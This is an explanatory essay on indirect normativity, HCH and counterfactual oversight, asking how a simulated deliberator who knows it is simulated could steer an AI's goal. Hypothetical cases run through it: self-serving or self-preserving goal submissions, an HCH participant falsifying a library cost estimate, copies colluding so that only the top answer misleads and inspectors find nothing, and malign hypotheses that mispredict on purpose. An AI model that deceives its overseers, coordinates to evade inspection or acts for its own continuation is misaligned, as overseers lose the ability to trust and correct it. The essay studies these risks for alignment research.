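# When the simulated person who defines an AI's goals knows they are simulated

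## What does it mean to define an AI's goal by a simulated person's deliberation?

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Designers specify a procedure that would find the values the AI should act on, rather than listing those values themselves, and make the AI's goal whatever the procedure would find. For example, the procedure could ask what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity*. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the entry cites chapter 13 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

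Philosophers still disagree about ethics after more than two thousand years, so a designer who has to specify an AI's values on a deadline will probably get them wrong, and a very capable AI would then pursue the wrong values very effectively. One family of proposals therefore gives the question to a simulated human, the deliberator, who thinks for as long as they need, with every resource they could want, and then states a conclusion. The defining process is the whole computation, including the deliberator and their simulated surroundings. The outer AI acts in the real world and takes the output of the defining process as its goal.

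### The 2012 formalization

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the idea its first precise form in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and claimed only that it was the first exact specification of a goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences. When he announced the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the title *formalizing value extrapolation*, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition lets people raise precise objections. Several of the objections that people still discuss first appeared in forum readers' comments.

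The definition starts with detailed recordings of one person's brain (neuroimaging data). H is the mathematical model that a brute-force search through possible models would pick out as explaining the recordings. Nobody runs the search, which would take an absurd amount of computation; it only has to be well defined. T is an idealized computer with unlimited memory and time. One reply in the thread says that T could be the mathematical definition of a Turing machine with an input tape, or a formal specification of Python with unlimited memory. The definition then connects H to T, lets the simulated person work until they submit an output, and uses that output to define the AI's goal, U.

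If the deliberator uses the imaginary computer, T, to run a program that never stops, the terminal hangs and never returns any output. The essay, in a passage that a commenter quotes in *formalizing value extrapolation*, warns that this could be catastrophic and that no complete safety net is possible. A reader asked why the deliberator could not simply kill the program. The reply was that it is easy to add a cut-off for jobs that should take less than, say, a million years, but that the deliberator should also be able to run computations of any length, which a fixed limit would prevent. Someone then proposed giving T an instruction that reports whether a program will ever halt. No real computer can have such an instruction, but nobody is going to build T, so the only drawback is that T becomes somewhat harder for the outer AI to reason about.

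*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, objects that the scheme's mathematics merely hides the ethical choices. For example, someone must decide whether the model of the brain should include hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity to suffer, from hunger among other things, may be a large part of why people care about the suffering of others. Someone must also choose whose brain to use and how long the thinking should last. The objection seems right about H, although designers face fewer such choices when a search fits the model to brain recordings than when they build it by hand. The objection is weaker for the simulated surroundings, because the deliberator can rebuild those from the inside.

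Christiano expected the person to start by rebuilding them. In the comments on *formalizing value extrapolation*, he guessed that the person would first make themselves an extremely pleasant place to work, then create a community to work with, made up of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. He also expected that anyone who found themselves among apparently infinitely powerful computers would soon realize "that you are in a hypothetical situation", and he added that such a discovery would change his own views about how much people in hypotheticals matter morally. So the 2012 design does not require the deliberator to be unaware of the simulation, and Christiano counted their awareness among the things that might shift their values.

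Commenters listed many ways the deliberation could go wrong without anyone scheming. A person with total control over their surroundings might create an attractive companion, then other comforts, and put off the assignment forever. They would also have to keep their values from drifting over an immense stretch of time while founding and governing a society of emulations, which one commenter thought far too hard for a single person. These are failures of wisdom or stamina. A different problem arises if the person reasons well but picks an answer for what it will make the outer AI do. A longer or more comfortable deliberation would not obviously fix that.

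### Predicting the result without running the process

Since T has no limits, no physical computer could run the defining process, but the outer AI does not have to run it. As a commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* pointed out, an AI instructed to follow whatever program X would output only has to reason about X's likely output, so one could give the goal to an AI that starts out on weak hardware.

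*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to a number that is easy to define but infeasible to compute, the number $n$ of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. The definition fixes $n$ exactly, and we can estimate its size, since by the prime number theorem roughly one number in $8.8 \times 10^{29}$ in that range is prime. But no known method could determine, on any computer that could physically exist, whether $n$ is odd or even.

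An outer AI would likewise know some coarse facts about U but not the fine ones. For many decisions the coarse facts are enough, because the AI only has to judge which of two actions U favours. The essay's example, again as the commenters quote it, is torture. People suspect, without simulating anything, that a humane person who reflected for a long time would not endorse torturing humans. If the AI can do any reasoning that people can, it can reach the same suspicion and avoid torture from the start, before it knows U in any detail.

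The "if" is crucial there, and a commenter challenged it by altering the definition. The altered version replaces the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash of them, a short scrambled fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and adds an instruction to begin by searching for the recordings that match it. Mathematically, the definition still picks out the same brain, the same deliberation and the same U. People who know where the hash came from can still say that U probably condemns torture, but an AI that has only the formal definition and cannot break the hash has no basis for saying so. People's guesses about U therefore come from background knowledge about whose brain it is and what people are like, not from the definition.

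Christiano replied that the AI could use that knowledge, since it can see that humans predict one another well and can copy their methods or ask them. But he added that the process has to work for the reasons its designers believe it works; otherwise their expectations about U are worthless as evidence. The commenter objected that the AI would need a workable model of a human before it could use human methods, and that it was unclear what it could ask, or how people would answer, when nobody can formalize "torture". The second part of this objection now looks weak, because language models trained on ordinary text predict people's judgements about torture quite well without a brain scan or a formal definition. The first part has held up better. An AI can have an excellent model of how living people talk and still lack good grounds for predicting what an exact mathematical object, built from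 a scan and an infinite computer, would output after a thousand years. Christiano later gave this as a reason for redefining the goal in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge.

The AI might also find the process too hard to predict and try to compute as much of it as it can. One commenter feared that it might "eat the universe" for the computing power. Another thought this unlikely to be the main problem, because an AI that could work out that it should take over the world for the sake of U could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying the world. That commenter worried more that an AI with realistic resources would be unable to make sense of the definition and would never do anything.

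In every version, the outer AI acts on its estimate of the output. If the real answer to the mathematical question is "protect people" but the AI's best estimate is something else, the AI follows its estimate. An agent that could bias the estimate would therefore have as much power over the AI as one that could change the deliberator's mind.

### A utility function or a single number

In the discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano explained that the defining process can do anything before it returns a single number, which the outer AI tries to make as high as possible. The more obvious output would be a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each way the world could go. The outer AI would then predict the rule and choose the actions with the highest expected score.

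An AI can influence the number that a fixed computation outputs, even if the computation gets no input from the real world, as long as it contains a description of the AI. Suppose the deliberator concludes that a flourishing world deserves a score of 0.9 and a neglected one 0.2. If the process outputs a utility function, the deliberator provides these scores, and the outer AI works out which world its actions lead to. If the process outputs a number, the deliberator writes a program that simulates the outer AI and its surroundings, observes which world results, and returns that world's score. The outer AI's goal is to make this number high. It reasons that the process returns 0.9 only if an AI like itself brings about the flourishing world, so it brings that world about without receiving any signal from the process.

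Using a single number spares the designers from deciding in advance what sort of object a utility function should score, and it gives the deliberator finer control. Christiano wanted the deliberator to be able, for example, to encourage the outer AI to replace itself with a different sort of agent. But the deliberator then has to model the AI, or at least reason about it, while the AI reasons about the deliberator. One commenter would have forbidden this, at least at first. In that version, the process would take no input, output its result blindly, and treat running the outer AI inside it as just as dangerous as running any other unsafe AI there. Another commenter doubted that a self-contained computation could hold an adequate map of the real world, since observations of that world have to come in somewhere. That doubt seems serious. The outer AI can supply the observations itself if it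 is given a utility function, but a deliberator who outputs only a number must somehow simulate a world whose current state they have never seen, or average over many candidates for it.

### HCH

HCH, a later construction of Christiano's, replaces one person who thinks for centuries with a great many people who each think for a short time. The name stands for "humans consulting HCH" and is deliberately circular, because HCH's answer to a question is the answer a human would give if they could ask HCH further questions.

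Suppose a town must choose between building a flood wall and moving the threatened houses, based on cost over fifty years. The human at the top asks one simulated copy of themselves for the cost of the wall and another for the cost of moving. The first copy consults two more copies, who report 40 million to build and half a million a year in upkeep, and it answers 65 million. The second copy also consults two, who report 60 million to buy the houses and 2 million to clear the land, and it answers 62 million. The human at the top compares the totals and recommends moving the houses. This is HCH with two levels of help and seven people, each doing no more than a few minutes' work. With two questions per person and twenty levels, the number of people passes two million. The full definition has no bottom level, so here too an AI would have to predict the answer or learn to approximate it, and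 each participant can ask whether they are the original human or one of the copies.

### The universal prior

To predict anything, the outer AI needs some view of which explanations are plausible before the evidence comes in. The standard idealization is the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data, and it gives a program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long the weight

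$$w(p) = 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

so that each extra bit halves the weight. (The programs are in a code where no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) The probability of a string of data is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with that string.

Suppose there were only three programs. The first is 8 bits long and prints zeros forever. The second is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The third is 12 bits long and prints 01 three times and then ones forever. Their weights are 1/256, 1/1024 and 1/4096, or about 76%, 19% and 5% of the total before any data arrive. If the data are 010101, the program that prints zeros is eliminated at the second digit, even though it is the shortest. The other two match all six digits and their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the predictor gives an 80% chance that the next digit is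 0 and a 20% chance that it is 1. If it is 0, only the alternating program remains.

The universal prior covers all programs, so it can't be computed exactly, and real systems can at best approximate it. Some of these programs describe an entire universe, with physical laws, a history and inhabitants, along with a rule for reading the predicted data from some spot in it. Christiano was uneasy about this part of the scheme from the beginning. In the thread under *formalizing value extrapolation*, he said "the sketchy part" was that the AI would look at the world and draw mathematical conclusions by assuming that its environment was sampled from such a distribution.

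### Causal and updateless reasoning

How a deliberator responds to knowing that an AI is predicting them depends on how they make decisions. A causal reasoner compares actions by what each would cause and treats the past as fixed, including any prediction already made about their choice.

An updateless reasoner picks the policy that does best across all the situations in which something runs or predicts their decision procedure, and sticks to it even after learning which situation is the actual one. The usual example is a bet with a reliable predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the person for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays them $10,000, but only if it predicts that they would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, a causal reasoner refuses, because paying would only lose them $100. The updateless reasoner pays, because a policy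 of paying gains $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing gains nothing.

Perhaps no machine is running the deliberator, and the only trace of their decision is in an AI's forecast of it. A deliberator who counts only the effects of their answer on the world around them has no obvious way to take that forecast into account. An updateless deliberator treats the forecast as another place where the decision is made, and may choose their answer based on what the AI will then do. This is called acausal influence, where one agent affects another's choice only through the other's reasoning about what the first would do. The AI could also influence the deliberator in this way.

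People disagree about how much of this the designers must settle beforehand. A commenter on the 2012 proposal argued that the designers have to understand from the start how the outer AI uses the output, because nobody can stop the AI afterwards and it will optimize for that output forever. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano wrote that he was not yet convinced that people can't delegate decision theory to an AI.

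### Where strategy can enter

Strategic behaviour can enter such a design in three ways. First, the deliberator may work out that their conclusion sets the goal of a powerful AI and submit whatever serves their own ends.

The second route involves agents who predict or simulate the deliberator. One is the outer AI, whose task would be easier if the deliberator gave it a goal that is easy to satisfy. There may also be outside simulators, agents elsewhere who run the same person for their own purposes and reward certain answers.

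The third route is inside the predictor. Some of the programs that the universal prior weighs describe worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who might make correct predictions for as long as it suits them and then deliberately make a wrong one. Such a program is called a malign hypothesis. The outer AI would then pursue a goal that the deliberator never chose, even if the deliberator were honest and no one tampered with their deliberation.

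## What can the simulated person work out about their situation?

A deliberator can submit a self-serving goal on purpose only if they realize their answer sets an AI's goal. How easily they can work this out depends mostly on what the designers let them see.

### Three kinds of surroundings

In the simplest case, the designers leave a briefing in the simulated room. It explains that the reader is a model of a particular person's brain, that they have unlimited time and computing power, and that an AI will pursue whatever they conclude. The simulated person can confirm parts of this by trying out the computer. But the briefing can only describe the definition of the AI's goals. The designers wrote it before the AI existed, so they could not say which machines, if any, would be working out the answer. The simulated person would read the same words whether the outer AI were estimating its goal,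 a student were running part of the definition as an exercise, or an outside simulator had copied all of it.

Even a fully informed deliberator does not know who is running the process, how often, or for what use. They could narrow down the possibilities with the imaginary computer, T, by simulating many possible histories, finding those in which somebody writes down this exact definition, and looking at what happens next. They would learn which uses are common, but not which one they are part of.

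Even without the briefing, the deliberator would find it obvious that they are simulated. Their last memory is of lying in a scanner, and they are now in a plain room with a terminal that factors million-digit numbers instantly, which no known physics allows. They would also know that they are not the original, because the person in the scanner got up, went home and never saw the room. The simulation's purpose is harder to guess. A volunteer for an AI project would probably guess it at once, while someone whose recordings came from a hospital archive might suspect a psychology experiment.

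Designers could make the room look more ordinary, but only up to a point. A reply in *What is paul-boxing?* describes the deliberator's "favorable" environment as probably a more important part of the 2012 proposal than the model of a boxed human. But that environment also reveals the simulation, because nobody normally has a thousand years of leisure and an infinite computer.

HCH needs no such environment. A participant sits at a desk with one question and perhaps an hour to answer it. Nothing in the room looks odd, so the best clue is the question. In the flood example, a real official might ask "should the town build a wall or move the houses?", while "what does a year's upkeep of the wall cost?" looks like a fragment of somebody else's problem. In the version with twenty levels of help, just over half of the participants are on the bottom level and receive only fragments. But someone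 who gets the whole question can't conclude that they are the original, because an AI that approximates HCH has to predict the person at the top too. The participant also doesn't learn who asked, or whether anyone will act on the answer.

### Counterfactual oversight

One of Christiano's designs, described in his essay *Human in counterfactual loop* on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, lets the participant quantify their uncertainty. An AI system has a huge number of decisions to make, and a human overseer has time for very few of them. Each time the system needs the overseer's judgement, it flips a heavily biased coin. If the coin lands heads, which in his example happens 0.001% of the time, the system consults the overseer, who may take hours and answer long after the system has acted. Otherwise, it consults nobody. In both cases, the system predicts what the overseer would eventually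 say if the coin landed heads, and acts on that prediction.

The aim is to get careful human judgement quickly and with little human effort. One person can oversee many machines, and can think about each case for far longer than a machine could wait. The few real consultations keep the overseer in practice and give the predictor a concrete event to predict and some data to learn from. Christiano allowed that a predictor that could handle more extreme counterfactuals might not need a human at all, and could predict what Bob would say if somebody had trained him for the job.

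The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano to study the approach. Wei Dai (2019) connected the same arrangement with counterfactual oracles in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. These oracles are question-answering AIs that train only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads their answers.

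Random checking protects against an AI that behaves well only when someone is looking. In Christiano's version, in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the cases to label are chosen at random after the learner has acted. A learner that can't foresee the choice can't treat the labelled cases differently, so if it behaves well on those, it must behave well on the others.

The overseer is in a similar position, but the results are worse. The system predicts what the overseer would say if it really consulted them, in the real office and with all of their memories. A real overseer who asks to see the coin sees heads, and so does the predicted one. The overseer could not carry out any test in the office to find out whether they are real or predicted.

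The Arbital essay argues that, with a strong predictor, we can trace any failure either to the predictor or to something that would also have gone wrong under ordinary human oversight. This seems to miss the case of an overseer who would answer honestly if each answer took effect directly, but might answer differently once they know that nearly all of their "consultations" are predictions. The system would then go wrong even though the predictor was accurate and ordinary oversight would have worked.

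### How sure should the overseer be?

Suppose the system predicts the overseer's answer to every question, and the real overseer sees 1 question in 1,000. An overseer who thinks that each prediction involves somebody having the experience of answering would count 1,000 predicted experiences for every real one, and so put the probability that they are a prediction at 99.9%. If the real overseer sees only 0.001% of questions, which is Christiano's figure, the probability rises to 99.999%. An overseer who thinks that prediction creates no experience would put it at 0%, because only the real overseer would experience answering.

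The answer is less clear for an overseer who is unsure whether predictions involve experience. If she gives that view a 10% chance, the simple calculation multiplies 10% by 99.9%, her chance of being a prediction if the view is true, and gets about 10%. But some philosophers hold that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more people are in that person's position. That rule multiplies the odds of the 10% view by 1,001, so the same overseer, with the same evidence and the same initial opinion about minds, ends up 99% sure of being a prediction.

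The 99.9% relies on a step also used in Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument, which holds that if far more simulated people than unsimulated ones have experiences like ours, we are probably simulated. People usually justify the step from "there are many" to "I am probably one of them" with an even split: someone who can't tell which of several people they are should give each possibility equal weight. Suppose there are a hundred closed offices, one in a real building and ninety-nine in a simulation. Every occupant reads the same truthful notice explaining this and holds a ticket with a random number. The occupant with ticket 62 should be about 99% sure of being simulated, because a random number gives them no reason to be confident that they are the one real occupant.

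The main objection is that the ratio of simulated to real people only matters among people who observe the same things. If every simulated office looks out on the sea and the real one looks out on a car park, an occupant who sees a car park knows they are real, however many simulated occupants there are. The original simulation argument has the same problem. Even if our descendants simulate billions of people with twenty-first-century lives, they will have lost most of the details, and probably none of those people will see the exact arrangement of papers on a given reader's desk today. On the argument's own assumptions, that reader can therefore conclude that they are not simulated.

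This feels like a cheat, and a decent reply is that the papers only help because the story began by putting them in an unsimulated office. A similarly structured story could put the same papers in a simulated office, and someone who believes that simulations are common has no obvious reason to think that story much less likely in advance. But whether this reply works depends on which stories count as similar and how probable each is before any evidence, and nobody has a settled method for deciding that.

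The overseer can mostly avoid this dispute. The system has to predict the response to this question, on this desk, so there is no car park to look for. If predictions involve experience, the counting argument is stronger here than in its original use. It has a different problem in full HCH, which contains infinitely many copies of one original. Dividing probability evenly among the participants would give each a probability of zero. The weaker rule that a participant with no distinguishing evidence should not be nearly certain of being the original still seems right.

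Christiano himself has been suspicious of counting observers. In *We can imagine two regimes*, Christiano (2015) considered an AI, rather than a person, that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation, and he classed this as a failure of learning. He hoped that after wrongly predicting a hundred times that it was in a simulation, the AI would learn the general principle that it isn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned whether the belief is an error if distant superintelligences really are running millions of copies of the AI. Christiano held that the uniform prior over observers was the learning failure, and that calling such beliefs "true" or "false" presupposes too much philosophy.

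The overseer, at least, can't use a track record to determine whether they are simulated. Someone who has gone home after a hundred consultations remembers a hundred apparent refutations of the 99.9% figure, but the prediction is about a person with the same hundred memories. The rule "assume I'm real" is right whenever anyone can check it, yet if predictions involve experience, it is still wrong about 999 times in 1,000.

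### Is a predicted person anywhere?

Much of this depends on how the AI makes its predictions. Anyone can predict that a lifelong vegetarian will turn down a steak, and nobody thinks that making this prediction creates another person. But an AI might instead work out the state of every neuron in the overseer's brain, moment by moment and in the right order. It would then have done everything an emulation does, so it is hard to see what it would mean to say that it had only calculated what an emulation would have done. Models can have any level of detail between these two, and there is no agreed point at which somebody starts to have experiences.

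A model's predictive accuracy doesn't help to find that point. *What is paul-boxing?* notes that how a brain is physically represented makes little difference to predictions about the person. A coarse model of someone with predictable habits could be right every time and contain nothing resembling their inner life.

The designs differ in whether an AI could run the simulation. The outer AI can't run the 2012 defining process, so there may never be anyone in the room with the infinite computer. Simulating an hour of an overseer's working day would take far less computation, and an AI with a good brain scan and enough hardware could perhaps emulate the whole hour.

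Suppose, then, that nobody runs the 2012 process and that unexecuted computations have no experiences. The definition still fixes what the deliberator would say, and they would probably say that they are conscious. They might then reason, "I am having experiences, so someone must be running me. The AI that wants my answer can't run an unlimited computer. Therefore someone with far more computing power is doing it." The conclusion is false, but the outer AI still has to predict it, along with whatever the deliberator then does to please the imagined simulator. A more careful deliberator would notice that they would make the same argument whether or not anyone was running them.

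Acting on the thought "I have experiences, so I exist" can do harm even if simulated people don't exist, because predictions of what a person would do still affect the real world. As a rule for forming beliefs, the thought looks fine. Everyone who actually has it is right, and if the people who would be wrong don't exist, no one is ever mistaken. But suppose an overseer concludes that they are real, so the coin must have landed heads, the system acted hours ago, and a careless answer will do no harm. A good predictor will foresee this carelessness for all 1,000 questions. The system will then make 1,000 careless decisions, whether 1,001 people thought carelessly or only one did.

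### What the answer controls

Whether that overseer made a mistake depends on how they should make decisions. Suppose the overseer owns a firm whose payments the AI system approves. Checking a payment properly takes the overseer an evening, which they value at $50. A decision based on a proper check saves the firm $200 compared with one based on a hasty answer. As before, there are 1,000 questions and one real consultation, and the system acts on its prediction every time.

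| | Thinks prediction creates experience | Thinks prediction creates no experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal reasoner** | Is 99.9% sure of being a prediction that the system will use. An evening worth $50 saves about $200, so they check. | Is sure of being real, and the system uses the prediction instead. An evening worth $50 saves nothing, so they don't check. |
| **Updateless reasoner** | A policy of checking costs 1,001 evenings, or $50,050, and saves $200,000, so they check. | A policy of checking costs one evening, or $50, and saves $200,000, so they check. |

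The causal reasoner in the first column doesn't need an unusual decision theory, because they think they are probably inside the system's calculation, and the result of that calculation causes the decision. The updateless reasoner checks even if they believe nobody is inside the calculation. Only a causal reasoner who denies that predictions involve experience sees no connection between their answer and the 1,000 payments.

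Even that person has some reason to be careful, because the real answer becomes training data and influences later predictions. But Christiano expected a sophisticated AI to need very few direct observations of the overseer, and the fewer it needs, the less any one answer matters. Designers who wanted a deliberator without leverage over the AI might therefore look for a causal reasoner who doubts that predictions have experiences. In this example, though, such an overseer wouldn't bother to check the payments.

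The $200,000 figure also depends on the AI's prediction following the overseer's reasoning closely. Suppose the AI uses a coarse model in which the overseer nearly always checks, and the real overseer thinks of a clever argument for not checking, or for approving a cousin's invoices. The model leaves that argument out, so accepting it doesn't change the prediction and gives the overseer no control over the AI. An AI that reproduced the overseer's thinking step by step would reproduce the argument too, and would approve the cousin's invoices whenever they came up. Before trying to exploit the AI, a deliberator would need to know which kind of predictor they face, and they would find little evidence about that in either the ordinary office or the room with the infinite computer.

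## How could the simulated person steer the AI for their own ends?

The outer AI's goal is whatever the defining process outputs, so a deliberator who wants a palace can make the palace the goal. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* described the deliberator's position as "living in its goal definition". The deliberator doesn't have to deceive the outer AI the way a financial adviser who wants a client's money has to deceive the client. An outer AI that predicts the output correctly has made no mistake, and it has no better goal to compare the output with.

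Steering is therefore a fault only relative to what the designers intended, and even that comparison can be hard to make. Two deliberators could submit the same text, a goal that puts their own welfare above everyone else's, for different reasons. One has studied ethics for a thousand years and sincerely concluded that egoism is correct and people ought to pursue their own interests. The other rejects egoism and wants to be rich. Designers who promised to accept the results of careful reflection would have to accept the first output, and they could not tell it from the second. A commenter in the same thread raised egoism as an objection to the whole scheme, since honest and dishonest deliberation could produce the same goal.

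Deception matters again when someone else will use the output as an answer. In HCH, a participant's reader takes "the wall would cost 65 million" as a claim about the wall, and the claim can be false. People can also lie in the 2012 process once the deliberator has filled it with other people, because whoever sits at the terminal relies on colleagues' reports. Only the person who submits the final output can steer the AI without misleading anyone.

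### Private advantage

A selfish goal is hard to write because the deliberator has to specify who should benefit. Money sent to the person who was scanned wouldn't help the deliberator, who is a simulated copy of that person. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an essay on how agents should choose when a predictor may be simulating them, assumes that a simulated agent would act for its real-world counterpart's benefit rather than its own. Its author isn't sure this assumption is reasonable.

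A deliberator who cares about themselves as the simulated person would have to bring that person into the real world. They could make the outer AI's goal to build a large computer, recreate their mind as it was at the moment of submission, and give the resulting person whatever they ask for. The commenter who raised egoism feared that the AI would value the simulated people instead of the biological ones in this way, and considered this a general problem for indirect normativity. If a designer wants an AI that looks after them, a faithful copy of the designer will want the AI to look after the copy instead.

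How much everyone else would lose depends on how much the deliberator wants. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a deliberator who claimed one in a billion would own at least a hundred, and hardly anyone would notice. A deliberator who always wanted more would be much worse. If the AI's goal awarded one point for humanity flourishing and a hundredth of a point for each happy copy of the deliberator, the AI would sacrifice humanity as soon as that made room for more than a hundred extra copies.

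Careful designers could probably choose someone honest enough not to abuse their position right away. But the evidence about any candidate comes from a few decades of ordinary life, among neighbours and colleagues who would notice a theft. Nobody knows how anyone would behave after a thousand years of total control over their surroundings. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* imagined kidnapping someone, putting them in a box and telling them to spend the rest of their life on an easy moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. After ten years, the prisoner might give the wrong answer out of spite. The pleasant surroundings that Christiano expected should make resentment less likely, but they wouldn't address the effects of power.

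Choosing a trustworthy person also works only if long deliberation improves their opinions about ethics while preserving their concern for other people. If their opinions didn't need to improve, the designers could ask for them on the first day. But their concern for others could change too, because it is one of the things they will be thinking about. A shorter deliberation would put less strain on that concern but leave less time to think. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers a more hopeful possibility, that the right values are so evident that almost every thinker eventually reaches them. It would then hardly matter whom the designers scanned, but the post does not consider this certain enough to bet the future on. If thinkers can arrive at different values, choosing a trustworthy person gives much less assurance about the values they will end up with.

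### Survival and the treatment of simulated people

A deliberator who doesn't want riches might still not want to die. If the process stops when they submit an output, they could end up thinking about their impending death instead of the question, as the commenter with the Brad example warned. The fear may be reasonable, since *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* argues that we should expect simulated agents to be conscious if they behave as unsimulated people would. Whether or not the deliberator is conscious, this fear may change what they write, and the outer AI has to predict the changed output.

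The simplest way for the deliberator to go on living is to submit nothing. The outer AI doesn't wait for the result, so they could take an extra million years without holding it up. But if they never submit anything, the outer AI has no goal. A deliberator who wanted to finish the job and survive could submit a good goal on the condition that the AI continue the simulation from the moment of submission. For one person, that might take a single computer, which seems fair compensation for a thousand years' work. It would take more if the deliberator has spent those years founding a civilization and wants everyone in it to survive too.

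The deliberator might also act on behalf of others by submitting a goal that gives simulated people the same weight as biological ones, which many readers would consider just. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* worried that an AI with this goal might neglect biological people entirely, because the same resources could probably support far more simulated people. The commenter also disliked the alternative of giving some people less weight just because they live in a machine. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them while also keeping them from threatening humanity. A deliberator is a good example, since disregarding the simulated person's interests may both wrong that person and give them a reason to steer the AI.

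This would not clearly be a misuse of the deliberator's power. The designers provided that power to be used well, and a person of good will may do so. If simulated people do matter, a deliberator who gives them weight has corrected the designers' mistake. But over a thousand years, the deliberator could keep their good will and come to direct it at different people. By then, their friends and colleagues would all be simulated, and they would not have met a biological human since the scan. Relying on their good will assumes that they would still care about biological humans as much as on the first day, even when those humans' interests conflicted with those of close friends.

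### Answering a different question

In the 2012 design, the deliberator can hardly go beyond the question, because the question is what the AI should do about everything. But HCH participants get narrow questions, and a well-meaning participant may have something in mind that is more important than the question they were given.

The best argument that they would act on it comes from a related proposal, debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training AI systems by having two agents take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* imagines asking two extremely capable debaters for 2 + 2. Alice answers 4. Bob ignores the question, describes a practical way to make a global catastrophe less likely, and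 argues convincingly that rewarding such answers is best for the world. A judge who cares about consequences picks Bob. The judge could instead follow the rules and ask for Bob's plan tomorrow, but Bob can argue that too much would be lost by waiting, since the expansion of the universe carries about two stars out of reach every second, by the essay's very rough estimate.

One commenter objected that the judge can read both answers, use Bob's plan and still mark 4 as correct. The essay's author replied that the verdict also trains the debaters, so the judge has a reason to reward whoever is likely to raise the next alarm. The author leaves HCH for later work and warns that a practical version would contain an AI assistant rather than people in a box. The commenter's objection is weaker in HCH, because the participant writes only one answer and the reader sees nothing else. A participant with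 enough space can still write "4" and add the warning underneath, which misleads nobody. Participants are tempted to mislead when they think the honest answer would itself do harm.

Suppose a council clerk asks HCH, "We have $20,000 to spare. What would it cost each year to open the library on Sundays?" The participant asks one copy about staff and another about heating and lighting. The first calculates that two librarians, each working six hours on fifty Sundays at $30 an hour, would cost $18,000. The second puts heating and lighting at $80 a Sunday, or $4,000 a year, so the honest answer is $22,000.

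Before she writes down her estimate of $22,000, the participant thinks about what the clerk will do with it. The council will drop Sunday opening if the figure is above $20,000. She grew up in a library like this one, and she is sure that opening on Sundays is worth an extra $2,000. The estimate is rough anyway, since the heating might turn out cheaper. In an ordinary job she would still write $22,000, because the council would see the bills within a year and ask her about them. But she is probably a copy who will be gone within the hour, so nobody will be able to ask her. She writes $19,500. The council opens the library on Sundays, runs $2,000 over, and makes up the difference by cancelling some children's swimming lessons, which the clerk knew about and she didn't.

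A real participant could reason the same way and be wrong about the bills. The forum post *the simulation epiphany problem* describes a household robot called PAL that plans its movements by predicting what its owner, Dave, will do. Dave sees PAL taking the long way to the coffee machine. Since PAL never makes mistakes, he concludes that he must be a simulation PAL is using to test the long route. Delighted to have found his purpose, he picks PAL up and carries it to the machine. Replies to the post point out that the real Dave would reason the same way. In the library case, the real participant would also write $19,500 and still be there when the bills arrived. This gives every participant a selfish reason to be honest, though a weak one if copies vastly outnumber the original.

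### When every copy reasons alike

In the library example, only the participant at the top altered a figure. Her copies love libraries too, and if they guess what their questions are for, each might take off 10%. They would report $16,200 and $3,600, which add up to $19,800, and she could pass on a total below the limit in perfectly good faith. The effect multiplies over more levels. If $d$ people in succession each take 10% off a figure, the result is

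$$0.9^{d}$$

of the true value, or about 12% when $d$ is 20.

The simulated person can predict how her copies would lie, because she would do the same, and she can correct for it. The copies therefore gain nothing by lying to one another. They serve their shared aim best by telling each other the truth and misleading only the outside reader. Each copy can work this out alone, and they can mark their questions "from one of us" so that the others know when to be honest. Only the top answer would be misleading, so an inspector who checked every answer below it would find nothing wrong.

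All the answers would also be biased in the same direction. A thousand officials with different enthusiasms will overstate some costs and understate others, so their errors partly cancel, but a thousand copies of one library lover will understate the cost of libraries every time. Readers who noticed would correct for this or stop trusting HCH. So a participant who thinks about her policy, and not just this one answer, has to weigh a few Sunday openings against the usefulness of every answer HCH will ever give. Honesty then looks much better, at least for answers that readers can check.

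Designers could also look for a participant who answers the question as asked, whatever the consequences. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* calls this recruit Kant 2.0 and gives two reasons for doubt. Someone could talk him out of his rules, and a person who would calmly discuss lunch plans in a burning building doesn't have values that should guide an AI. The point about values seems too strong for everyday questions, since accountants routinely report unwelcome totals without having bad values. Persuasion is the bigger worry. A fresh copy's character has to stay stable for only an hour, which is a much safer assumption than a thousand years, but the notes that copies pass to each other can contain the results of millions of hours of thought, including arguments that no single person would have found. A participant who dismissed every surprising argument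 to guard against this would dismiss the correct ones too. Christiano's essay *Humans Consulting HCH* limits its best case to a human who is "suitably prudent and wise", and accepts that a more guarded human makes the system less capable.

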